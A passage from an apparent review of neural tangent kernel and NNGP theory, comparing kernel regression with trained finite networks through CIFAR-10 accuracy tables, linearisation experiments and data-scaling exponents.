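Avidan and colleagues take the width to infinity before the training time, and Lauditi and colleagues take the limits in the opposite order, but both reach the NNGP in the lazy case. Whether K or Θ applies in that case therefore depends on whether the noise vanishes before training erases the influence of the initialization. The strength of feature learning determines whether the resulting kernel is fixed in advance or depends on the data.

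### Kernels that adapt to the data

The two adaptive kernels use the usual regression formula with a learned kernel. The adaptive Bayesian kernel describes noisy training at equilibrium. Like the NNGP kernel, it is the average product of the last hidden layer's activations, but the average is over hidden weights that the targets have influenced. Finding it requires optimising all the layers' kernels together, because each affects the others.

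The adaptive NTK is the tangent kernel at the end of noise-free training with weight decay. For squared error and a decay coefficient λ, the training outputs f obey

df/dt = Θ_t (y − f) − λκf,

where κ is the power by which the output grows when all the weights grow together (2 for a bias-free ReLU network with two layers of weights). At a fixed point the two terms balance, and the prediction at a new input is

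f(x) = Θ_∞(x, X) (Θ_∞(X, X) + λκI)⁻¹ y.

The argument fails without weight decay, because the final function is then a sum of corrections made under a changing kernel, plus whatever remains of the starting function, and the final kernel alone can't reproduce it. Weight decay exponentially suppresses the early contributions. Lauditi and colleagues tested this by training networks with 5,000 hidden units on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Regression with the final tangent kernel matched the predictions of networks trained with weight decay, but not those of networks trained without it.

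A linear network shows how the targets enter the kernel. Suppose there is one hidden layer, each training input has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with the others, the target vector has length 1, and the noise is negligible. The NNGP kernel then has strength 1 in every direction. In the adaptive Bayesian kernel, the strength c in the direction of the targets satisfies c = 1 + γ₀²/c, and the other directions stay at 1. With γ₀ = 1, c is about 1.62. With two hidden layers, the strength in the target direction is about 1.47 in the first and 2.15 in the second, so the layer closer to the output adapts more.

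When classifying CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes or automobiles with γ₀ = 0.3, both adaptive kernels gave a lower test loss than the NNGP kernel once there were enough training images. With few images, the fixed NNGP kernel was sometimes better because the adaptive kernels overfitted. Networks of width 5,000 closely matched the adaptive kernels' predictions. Kernel regression can therefore still describe the final function of a network that learns features, but computing the kernel requires the targets.

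### Other attempts to connect the two kernels

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Kernel for Neural Network Learning*, propose a different connection, which they call the Unified Neural Kernel. It involves no random noise. They add a constant push to gradient descent,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ₀,

where θ₀ is the initial parameter vector. They conclude that the resulting kernel equals the NTK when t = 0 or λ = 0, and tends to the NNGP kernel as t goes to infinity for any other λ.

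The second conclusion is doubtful. Ordinary weight decay is proportional to the current parameters, so it weakens as they shrink, but this push never weakens. In any direction that does not affect the loss, the equation gives θ(t) = (1 − λt)θ₀. With λ = 0.01, the parameters reach zero at t = 100 and −2θ₀ at t = 300, and they keep growing in magnitude. They also remain multiples of their starting values, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat late parameters as almost independent of early ones in their derivation. In the theory of Avidan and colleagues, random noise provides that independence and weight decay keeps the variance finite.

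The experiments do not settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST and reported faster learning when they chose λ again at each epoch (pass through the data). With the finer of their two search grids, this method reached training accuracies of 92.57%, 95.06% and 96.31% in the first three epochs. Plain gradient descent reached 12.89% in the first epoch, then 92.56%, 95.04% and 96.29% in the next three. The apparent gain is almost entirely a shift of one epoch, probably due to when the accuracy was recorded. The coarser grid gave a small advantage beyond that shift. None of these measurements compares a trained network's predictions with regression using K or Θ.

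Two later projects, both presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also use the Langevin approach. In the 2025 workshop paper *Langevin Learning Dynamics in Lazy and Non-Lazy Wide Neural Networks*, Avidan and Sompolinsky compare linear networks that learn features with lazy ones and find that feature learning makes a network more resilient to noise and to small initial weights.

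*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) gives a single theory of regression with the NNGP kernel K that covers Bayesian inference, gradient flow with and without weight decay, and Langevin training. Since random features stay fixed, K governs the dynamics throughout training. The training method and stopping time determine how far the model has learned each eigenvector of K, which the theory uses to explain how early stopping affects test error. Noise and weight decay therefore move the mean from one kernel's solution to another's only when the hidden layers train too.

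### Which stage ordinary training reaches

Practitioners often stop training soon after the loss or the validation accuracy levels off. The noise in their training comes from small random batches, and its strength depends on the current errors. Both facts suggest that ordinary training of a wide network ends at the NTK stage.

With squared error, example i contributes (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) to the gradient. Once the network fits every target exactly, the gradient is zero on every batch and the batch noise stops, whereas white noise continues at full strength. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, analyse a continuous-time model with noise that vanishes at a perfect fit, no weight decay, and an initial output of exactly zero. They prove that the expected loss falls exponentially while the parameters remain near their starting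 point. If the output scale is large enough, with high probability the parameters never leave that neighbourhood, so there is no diffusive phase.

Even with persistent noise, diffusion takes a long time. In the training objective used by Avidan and colleagues, the time constant σ_p²/T is one over the weight-decay coefficient. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.0005, one time constant is 1/(0.1 × 0.0005) = 20,000 steps. A run that stops after a few thousand steps would complete only a small part of the diffusive phase.

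The case for the NNGP rests on the idea that a network's outputs may reach equilibrium before its weights do. Cohen and colleagues cite arguments that stochastic gradient descent approximately reaches the Langevin equilibrium if it runs for long enough at a low learning rate. They think it is unrealistic to expect every property of the weights to equilibrate, but point to earlier experiments in which the average outputs did, including with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, report that the loss and the outputs settle over similar times, and that equilibrium theory accurately predicts how networks behave after a reasonable number of epochs.

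The supporting results that Ringel and colleagues cite come from full-batch training at low learning rates. They are good evidence for the Langevin theory but provide little evidence about the noise from small batches. Avidan and colleagues only speculate that their results may carry over to small-batch noise.

Similar settling times also seem to conflict with the two-phase theory, in which the loss settles long before the test outputs do. They can be consistent with the theory if T is not very small, because the phases separate only if the slowest error pattern fades well within the time σ_p²/T. With σ_p² = 1 and T = 0.01, that time is 100, and any pattern with an eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) below 0.01 takes longer to fade.

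The NTK is therefore the better-supported description of a wide network trained on squared error, without weight decay, until it fits its targets. With weight decay or cross-entropy, the weights are more likely to diffuse somewhat, because the individual gradients never all reach zero. But the network would approach the NNGP posterior only if the batch noise acted like white noise, with equal strength in every direction. Batch noise generally varies in strength across directions and changes as the errors change, so a network that drifts away from the NTK solution may match neither kernel's prediction.

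## Accuracy of the two kernels and of finite networks on image classification

If wide trained networks end up near the NTK solution, regression with Θ should classify new images about as accurately as the networks do. Most tests of this use CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The kernels have been more accurate than some finite networks and less accurate than others, depending on architecture, depth, preprocessing and the amount of data.

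### CIFAR-10 results from 2017 to 2023

The first experiments with deep NNGP kernels, by Lee and colleagues in 2017, covered only fully connected networks. Novak and colleagues added convolutional kernels a year later. They reached 59.9% with a fully connected NNGP and 67.1% with CNN-VEC, as quoted in Lee and colleagues' 2020 comparison. The exact CNN-GAP kernel still seemed to require too much computation for a full dataset.

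Arora and colleagues made that computation practical in 2019, with an exact algorithm for the convolutional NTK and an efficient GPU implementation. They compared the kernel with finite networks of the same architecture, trained without data augmentation or batch normalisation (a way of rescaling activations during training). The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Layers | CNN-VEC network | CNN-VEC NTK | CNN-GAP network | CNN-GAP NTK |
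|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, ten points above Novak and colleagues' result. Whether the kernel or the network was more accurate depended on depth. With three layers, the kernel beat the network in both architectures. The CNN-GAP network was ahead from four layers on, and the CNN-VEC network overtook its kernel somewhere between six and eleven. The CNN-VEC network gained almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while its kernel was about as accurate at 21 layers as at 3. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that the NTK theory does not capture.

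In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained why averaging over positions helps the kernels so much. If pixels shifted off one edge of an image reappear at the opposite edge, the CNN-GAP kernel is, up to a constant factor, the average of the CNN-VEC kernel over all shifts of one of the two images. In the two-pixel example, the CNN-VEC kernel is 1 for image A with itself and 0 for A with its shifted copy B. The CNN-GAP kernel is the average of these values, 0.5, for both pairs.

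Li and colleagues proved that regression with the averaged kernel gives the same predictions as regression with the original kernel on a training set that contains every shifted copy of every image. Shifting both of the kernel's input images by the same amount leaves the original kernel unchanged, and all copies of an image have the same label, so by symmetry the regression gives every copy the same coefficient. The prediction then depends only on the sum of the kernel over the copies, which is a multiple of the averaged kernel. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 shifts, so the training set with all the copies would contain 51.2 million images.

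Large shifts also create unrealistic pictures, such as a car with its front on the right edge and its back on the left. Li and colleagues therefore allowed shifts of at most c pixels in each direction, a method they call local average pooling. With eight convolutional layers, the NNGP kernel scored 65.5% without pooling, 80.8% with c = 16 and 77.9% with global pooling. On Fashion-MNIST the best value was c = 4, probably because the clothes are already centred.

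They got their best result with an older preprocessing method, passing each image through 2,048 filters made from random patches of the training images before applying the kernel. With a mirrored copy of every image added, the NNGP reached 88.9% accuracy, about the same as AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, built kernels from the operations of a convolutional design called Myrtle. They preprocessed the images, added mirrored copies, solved the regression exactly and reached 89.8% accuracy. Lee and colleagues note that this kernel does not correspond to any finite network, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of an exact finite counterpart. They also note that its designers tuned it on the CIFAR-10 test set, so its score is probably a little too high.

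In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines. Their largest kernel covered five million images and took up about 100 terabytes. They solved the regression with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that requires only multiplying the kernel matrix by vectors.

A tuned Myrtle kernel reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on twenty altered versions of each training image, a million in all. As of March 2023, Adlam and colleagues knew of no higher published accuracy for a pure kernel method. A finite Myrtle network trained with augmented data had reached 96.0%, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. The accuracy gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs in the same ten classes, where the kernel scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

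Without augmentation, kernels could still match some modern networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. Adlam and colleagues cite 43.1% for ResNet-18 and 45.4% for ConvMixer-16, both finite networks. Full ImageNet images are usually 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. The computation for a pooling kernel grows with the square of the number of pixels, so each pair of ImageNet images would take 7⁴ = 2,401 times as much computation as a CIFAR-10 pair.

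In 2025, Avidan and colleagues and Lauditi and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, but they classified small two-class subsets to test theories of training, so their accuracies are not comparable with the ten-class results.

### A comparison with matched architectures

The kernels with record accuracy differ from finite networks in preprocessing, data and training as well as width. Lee and colleagues started their 2020 comparison from a base case designed to suit the theory, then changed one factor at a time.

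Lee and colleagues trained the base networks with squared error and a small constant learning rate, without weight decay, data augmentation or early stopping. They kept the learning rate at or below the critical rate, which they estimated from the largest eigenvalue of the empirical tangent kernel on 16 training images. Full-batch training would have been too slow for so many runs, so they used batches of 100 images for FCNs and 40 for convolutional networks. In separate tests, much larger batches did not change the course of training. They trained long enough for the networks to correctly classify more than 99% of a random sample of 5,000 training images.

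The kernels had the same depth, nonlinearity, filter size and initial variances as the networks. Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, used 5,000 to choose settings and tested on 10,000. For each kernel they tried 15 strengths of the diagonal regulariser, including zero. Because computing one CNN-GAP kernel took about 1,200 GPU hours, they ran the full set of experiments only on CIFAR-10 and repeated key ones on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

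The base accuracies, in percent, were:

| Architecture | Finite network, standard parameterisation | Finite network, NTK parameterisation | NTK regression | NNGP regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 47.8 | 46.2 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| CNN-VEC | 56.7 | 60.7 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| CNN-GAP | 80.3 | 80.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The kernels beat the FCN by more than 10 points and the CNN-VEC network by 6 to 10. The CNN-GAP network beat its kernels by 2 to 4 points. Larger learning rates and weight decay raised the best CNN-VEC network well above its kernels, but the best FCN trained without augmented data, at 55.9%, was still less accurate than its kernels.

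Lee and colleagues tested only one main depth for each architecture. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) asked whether the FCN result would hold in deeper networks, since three layers might be too few to learn useful representations. Arora and colleagues did not test FCNs, but their results suggest that the kernel's lead for CNN-VEC would disappear with more layers.

### Averaging over initialisations

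Part of the kernels' advantage comes from averaging over random seeds. Kernel regression gives the mean prediction, and a single network deviates from that mean, so even a single infinitely wide network would usually be less accurate than the kernel.

For example, suppose the output for an image's correct class exceeds the output for the closest rival class by 0.2 on average across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of single networks would give the rival class the higher output. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.2/√64 = 0.025, so the rival class almost never has the higher average output.

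Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different seeds. They also tried centring, which means subtracting the network's starting function, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues do. At infinite width, this alone would remove all the variation between seeds. The results for networks in the NTK parameterisation were:

| Architecture | One network | One centred network | Average of 64 | Average of 64 centred | NTK regression |
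|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 46.2 | 51.7 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| CNN-VEC | 60.7 | 58.1 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| CNN-GAP | 80.6 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 77.0 |

Averaging closes almost all of the gap for the FCN. It also reduced the FCN's squared test error in the standard parameterisation from 0.044 to 0.030, compared with about 0.031 for both kernels. Roughly a third of a single FCN's squared error was therefore variance between seeds. Centring alone brought the FCN less than halfway to the kernel, so much of this variance did not come directly from the starting function. A likely source is the tangent kernel, which differs slightly from one finite network to the next.

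Averaging CNN-GAP networks raised their accuracy to 8 points above NTK regression and 7 points above the NNGP. Variance cannot explain these results, because if the networks followed the NTK, their average would approach the accuracy of NTK regression as more networks were added. Centring made little difference for these networks. Lee and colleagues point out that in the infinite CNN-GAP network, the variance after training is small relative to the initial variance.

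The averaged CNN-VEC networks also beat their kernel, but centring them first removed most of the lead. In the infinite-width limit the starting functions average to zero, so centring should hardly affect an average of 64 networks. The drop in accuracy from 71.3% to 67.2% therefore suggests that networks with 512 channels were still some way from the limit. For single CNN-VEC networks, centring improved accuracy only in the standard parameterisation, from 56.7% to 60.8%, although Lee and colleagues write that it improves CNN-VEC.

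### Regularisation, precision and whitening

A kernel's measured accuracy depends on how the regression is set up. Lee and colleagues scale the diagonal regulariser by the average diagonal entry of the kernel matrix, because the entries of K and Θ differ in magnitude and an unscaled constant would regularise the two kernels by different amounts.

The regulariser has much the same effect as stopping training early. Adding a constant s to the diagonal of the kernel matrix leaves a fraction s/(λ + s) of an error pattern with eigenvalue λ, and gradient descent stopped at time t leaves exp(−ηλt). If s = 1/(ηt) and λ = 0.1s, the regulariser leaves 91% of the error and early stopping leaves 90%. At λ = 10s, they leave 9% and almost none. Both methods therefore fit the patterns with large eigenvalues and leave most of the error in those with small ones. Lee and colleagues found that the two gave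 similar validation errors, and that some early stopping or regularisation usually helped.

Numerical precision matters because the smallest eigenvalues can be lost in rounding errors. Numbers stored in 32 bits have a relative error of about 10⁻⁷. Lee and colleagues estimate that in a kernel matrix for 50,000 images, these errors can shift an eigenvalue by about 4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 64 bits. The eigenvalues of the CNN-GAP kernel fall off so quickly that 32-bit errors become a problem at around 10,000 images. The computed matrix may then have negative eigenvalues, which no true kernel matrix has. The eigenvalues of the FCN and CNN-VEC kernels fall off slowly enough that 32 bits are sufficient.

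A larger regulariser makes the calculation stable again, but it also discards information in the data about the patterns with small eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues used a fixed regulariser of 5 × 10⁻⁵, about the size of the 32-bit error, as did Li and colleagues. This seems to have done little harm on unprocessed images. With eight convolutional layers and global pooling, Li and colleagues obtained 77.4% for the NTK and 77.9% for the NNGP, close to the 77.0% and 78.0% that Lee and colleagues found with 64-bit numbers and a tuned regulariser.

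Whitening had a much larger effect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so most of the variation between images lies in broad patterns of light and dark. ZCA whitening rescales the data along the eigenvectors of the pixel covariance matrix, which makes fine details such as edges count for more. If v is the variance along one eigenvector and v̄ is the average variance, the regularised version divides that component by

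√(v + εv̄).

With ε = 0, every direction ends up with the same variance. This made both kernels and finite networks worse, probably because it amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. With a suitable ε, which was 1 for the convolutional kernels and 10 for the fully connected ones, whitening improved every kernel:

| Architecture | NTK, before and after | NNGP, before and after | Finite network (standard), before and after |
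|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 58.3 → 59.7 | 58.6 → 59.7 | 47.8 → 44.3 |
| CNN-VEC | 66.8 → 69.8 | 66.7 → 69.4 | 56.7 → 57.4 |
| CNN-GAP | 77.0 → 83.2 | 78.0 → 83.5 | 80.3 → 84.9 |

A CNN-GAP kernel with whitening is 3 points more accurate than an ordinary CNN-GAP network, but when both use whitening, the network is 1 to 2 points more accurate. The size of the gap between the finite and infinite CNN-GAP networks therefore depends partly on preprocessing.

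### Augmented data

Practitioners usually train image classifiers on randomly altered copies of the training images. A finite network can use fresh copies in every pass through the data with little extra computation. Solving kernel regression directly takes about a thousand times as much computation with ten times as many images.

Lee and colleagues solved many smaller regressions instead of one large one. Each used a copy of the training set in which about half the images were randomly flipped and cropped. They averaged the predictions over 50 copies for FCN and CNN-VEC and 32 for CNN-GAP. This is equivalent to setting the similarity between images in different copies to zero. Adlam and colleagues instead put all the altered images into one regression and used a wider range of alterations, such as changes in colour and contrast.

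| Architecture | Best kernel, averaged regressions | Kernel, one large regression | Network, small learning rate | Network, large learning rate and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 62.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| CNN-VEC | 73.2 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| CNN-GAP | 84.8 | not tested | 84.4 | 86.7 |

The network columns show the better result from the two parameterisations. Lee and colleagues' summary that kernels outperform fully connected networks holds for the original 45,000 images but not for augmented data, where even the networks trained with a small learning rate were more accurate than the kernels.

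For CNN-VEC, the single large regression scored 8 points higher than the averaged ones. Some of the kernels' earlier shortfall was therefore due to the approximation or to weaker augmentation, but the two methods differ in both respects, so their effects can't be separated here. Adlam and colleagues also raised the CNN-VEC kernel's accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images to 83.4% by training it on five million synthetic images from a generative model fitted to CIFAR-10.

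### Does the NNGP beat the NTK?

One might expect the NTK to be the better classifier, since it describes training in every layer and the NNGP describes training only the last. Lee and colleagues report that the NNGP usually does better. The size of its lead, in percentage points, varies with the setup:

| Setup | FCN | CNN-VEC | CNN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
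| Whitened images | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Whitened and augmented images | +0.9 | +2.7 | +1.1 |

Some of these differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error. An accuracy p measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/10,000), which is 0.49 points at 58% and 0.41 points at 78%. Because the two kernels classify the same images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If this happens on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. At that rate, the only difference without augmentation that stands out from sampling error is the 1.0-point lead on CNN-GAP.

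The NNGP's 2.7-point lead over the NTK for CNN-VEC with augmented data, 73.2% against 70.5%, is too large to be chance. But Lee and colleagues ran the augmented regressions without a diagonal regulariser, although they say that tuning it carefully is crucial for comparing the two kernels. The NTK may have trailed because it needed the regulariser more.

Li and colleagues found that which kernel is more accurate can depend on depth and dataset. On CIFAR-10 without pooling, the NTK was more accurate with five convolutional layers (66.6% against 63.5%), but the NNGP was more accurate with fourteen (66.8% against 65.5%). On Fashion-MNIST with global pooling, the NTK was ahead at all four depths tested, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. With the patch filters, the NNGP was ahead in every configuration. Li and colleagues used 32-bit numbers and the same regulariser throughout, which makes the pooling results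 less certain. Precision is unlikely to explain the reversal without pooling, since 32-bit rounding errors have little effect on those kernels, but tuning the regulariser might have reduced the differences.

The NNGP is at least as accurate as the NTK in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, but not in general. Lee and colleagues advise practitioners to try the NNGP first. It needs about half as much memory and computation as the NTK, which is a good reason to do so.

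### Equal accuracy does not mean equal predictions

The averaged FCNs and the NTK each classify about 58% of test images correctly, but not necessarily the same images. With these accuracies, they could both be right on anywhere from 16% to 58% of the images, or about 34% if their errors were independent.

Accuracy cannot identify which kernel a network follows. For CNN-VEC, K and Θ score 66.7% and 66.8%, so a network with the same accuracy would match both equally well. A network and its kernel may also have similar accuracy only because of the chosen depth. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the CNN-VEC network scores below its kernel at the smallest depth and far above it at the largest, so they must score about the same at some depth in between.

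A large difference in accuracy shows that two models label many images differently. The averaged CNN-GAP networks were 8 percentage points more accurate than NTK regression, so the two must have given different labels to at least 8% of the test images. Mean squared error is a stricter test than accuracy because it depends on the size of the outputs, not just on which one is largest. The averaged FCNs also matched the kernels on mean squared error, but models with the same average error can still make different errors on individual images.

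Comparing the outputs directly avoids this problem. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced the software library that Lee and colleagues used in 2020, does this on a small example. The average of 100 networks with 2,048 units per layer closely followed the infinite network in both loss during training and final predictions. The CIFAR-10 accuracy tables don't include this comparison, because they give only the total number of correct labels.

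## Whether trained image classifiers keep the kernel they start with

Researchers have also compared trained finite networks with their own empirical tangent kernels from before training and with linearised networks built from the same initial weights.

### Four tests of the kernel regime

These comparisons use four tests:

- The kernel test compares the empirical tangent kernel before and after training.
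- The prediction test trains a network and its linearised version from the same initial weights and compares their outputs on individual images.
- The accuracy test compares only the share of test images that each model classifies correctly.
- The scaling test trains both models on larger and larger datasets and compares how fast their errors fall.

If the kernel stayed exactly constant, the network would pass every test, because it would obey the same training equation as its linearised version. But a network can pass some tests and fail others.

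If training tripled every entry of the kernel, the outputs would follow the same path as under the original kernel, only faster, and end at the same predictions. This network would fail the kernel test but pass the accuracy and scaling tests. Many researchers therefore use a measure of kernel change that ignores scale, such as the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices before and after training.

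Cosine similarity can miss kernel changes that affect predictions. If a kernel matrix has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and training raises the smaller one to 5, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is 0.999, yet the error pattern with the small eigenvalue now shrinks five times as fast. If training stops before that pattern is close to zero, the network and its linearised version can make clearly different predictions.

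Two models can also have the same error at one dataset size and different errors at another. If both have a 10% error with 1,000 images, and their errors fall as m^−0.3 and m^−0.2 with the number of images m, their errors at 64,000 images are 2.9% and 4.4%. Conversely, if one model always makes twice as many errors as another, their errors fall with the same exponent even though their accuracies differ.

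### Wide networks that match their linearised versions

The most favourable results come from experiments that Lee and colleagues ran in 2019 alongside their convergence theorem. In one, a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units learned to separate 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. Its outputs on individual images, its individual weights and its losses all stayed close to those of the linearised network. The network's own initial kernel predicted the outputs better than Θ did.

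They also tested a wide residual network, a convolutional network with skip connections and many channels, in this case 1,024 in every layer. They trained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared error, batches of eight images and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The network and its linearised version again had similar outputs, losses and accuracies.

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) point out in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* that the residual network in this experiment seems to have reached slightly less than 80% accuracy on its training images, and that a gap in test accuracy seems to open towards the end of training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the earlier part of training, but weaker evidence about networks that fit every image.

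### How kernel change depends on architecture

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the kernel test to four kinds of network at many widths. They computed each network's tangent kernel on 25 random CIFAR-10 images, before and after training. The size of the change in the convolutional networks' kernels increased with width, although the theory predicts a decrease. Almost all of this change was rescaling, so they also measured the correlation between the two kernels, which ignores scale.

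By that measure, wide versions of a simple convolutional network kept nearly the same kernel. In fully connected networks with two and four layers, the correlation between the initial and trained kernels rose with width but fell at the largest widths, possibly because those networks were hard to train. In wide residual networks, the correlation fell as width increased. Removing either batch normalisation or the skip connections made it roughly constant across widths, but it still did not rise towards 1.

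This seems to conflict with the close match that Lee and colleagues found in a wide residual network, but the two experiments used different tests and initialisations. The network with 1,024 channels was still far from fitting its training data when training stopped, so its kernel may have changed little by then, or changed in ways that had not yet affected its outputs. The sample of 25 images also gives only a rough indication of how a kernel changes on a full dataset.

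### Linearised versions of LeNet and AlexNet

Samarin and colleagues asked how well the theory describes ordinary networks under ordinary training. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet, which has about 60 million. They trained each network and its linearised version on squared error with momentum and weight decay, choosing the settings that gave the ordinary network its best accuracy. For AlexNet they used ten classes of snakes from ImageNet, with 13,000 training images and 500 test images. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

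| Network | Dataset | Ordinary | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times as wide | Snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

Only the widest LeNet on MNIST comes close to passing the accuracy test. At ordinary width, the linearised LeNet was barely better on MNIST than logistic regression on the raw pixels, which scores about 92%. LeNet also failed the prediction test there. Its output on a validation image diverged from the linearised network's almost immediately, although the two became more similar as width increased. Each accuracy comes from a single run, but most of the gaps are far too large for that to matter.

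Much of the gap arises because the linearised networks could not fit their training data. Fitting ten outputs for each of 50,000 images with a linearised LeNet means solving 500,000 equations with 60,000 unknowns. The linearised LeNet classified only 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, while the ordinary LeNet reached about 92%. AlexNet has far more parameters than equations, yet its linearised version reached only 54.7%. Samarin and colleagues suspect that the gradients for different images lie mostly in a small number of directions, which makes the remaining directions very slow to learn. An exact solution of the regression might therefore score higher than these linearised networks. Even so, if the ordinary LeNet's kernel had stayed fixed during training, the network could not have fitted the training images so much better than its linearised version.

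Chizat and colleagues made training lazy by scaling up the network's output. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 convolutional network with six times the usual number of channels reached 89.7% accuracy in ordinary training and 61.7% in lazy training.

### When the linearised network is more accurate

Linearised networks are not always worse. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 images. They computed the eigenfunctions of a network's initial tangent kernel, which are patterns of values over the images, and used the sign of one eigenfunction at a time as a two-class label. Labels from eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues are harder for a kernel method to learn.

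As the eigenvalue fell, both the networks and their linearised versions became less accurate on new images. A ResNet-18 also needed more steps to fit the labels, and its weights moved further. But the linearised networks were considerably more accurate than the ordinary ones.

In another set of tasks, the label depended on which side of a plane through the input space each example lay. Here the ordinary convolutional networks were much more accurate. The initial kernel again predicted which tasks would be harder, through its alignment with the labels,

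α(f) = E[f(x) Θ̂₀(x, x′) f(x′)],

where f(x) is the label, +1 or −1, and the average runs over pairs of inputs. The alignment is large when inputs with the same label have similar gradients. The initial kernel can therefore rank tasks by difficulty even for networks that fail the accuracy test.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to changes in the kernel. During training, the kernel rotates mostly along a single axis, which helps the network fit the training labels quickly. The rotation can improve predictions on new images, but it can also cause overfitting, especially when the initial kernel already suited the task.

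### How fast error falls with more data

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) applied the scaling test under conditions meant to suit the theory. They used the NTK parameterisation, squared error, and the same training settings for the network and both kernels, with a learning rate low enough for training with either kernel to converge. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The network was a Myrtle design with 64 channels in its first layers.

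For each model, they fitted a curve in which the error falls roughly as m^−β and then levels off. The last column is calculated from β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

| Model | Exponent β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical kernel before training | 0.185 | 42 times |

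The network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000. On the task of telling odd digits from even ones in photographs of house numbers, the exponents were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19. The network's advantage on both tasks therefore grows with the dataset, which a comparison at one size cannot show.

The empirical kernel model is not quite the linearised network, because it omits the network's initial output. This makes little difference, since the network's error with 64,000 images changed only from 4.12% to 4.15% when Vyas and colleagues subtracted the initial output from it too.

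Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, well above the infinite kernel's. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the empirical kernel's accuracy rose steadily with width towards that of the infinite kernel. The network's accuracy rose at first, then fell towards the same level. The decline was clearer on the house numbers, where Vyas and colleagues could train networks with up to 4,096 channels on 1,000 images. They suggest that practical networks depart from the theory because their width is far smaller than the number of training examples, while the equivalence with kernels applies when it is far larger. Lee and colleagues also found in their 2020 comparison that accuracy did not always improve with width.

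The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, removed momentum or trained without early stopping, with exponents between 0.292 and 0.310. Lowering the learning rate had a larger effect. The exponent fell to 0.262 at a tenth of the original rate and to 0.204 at a thousandth, slightly below the infinite kernel's 0.213. The network may therefore match the infinite kernel's exponent if the steps are small enough, but similar exponents do not establish that the network's own kernel stayed fixed.

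### When the kernel changes

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs to find out when a network stops following its initial kernel. At various points they replaced the partly trained network with its linearised version and continued training that instead. Switching after three or four epochs gave a final error at most a third of that from linearising at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised network did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200.

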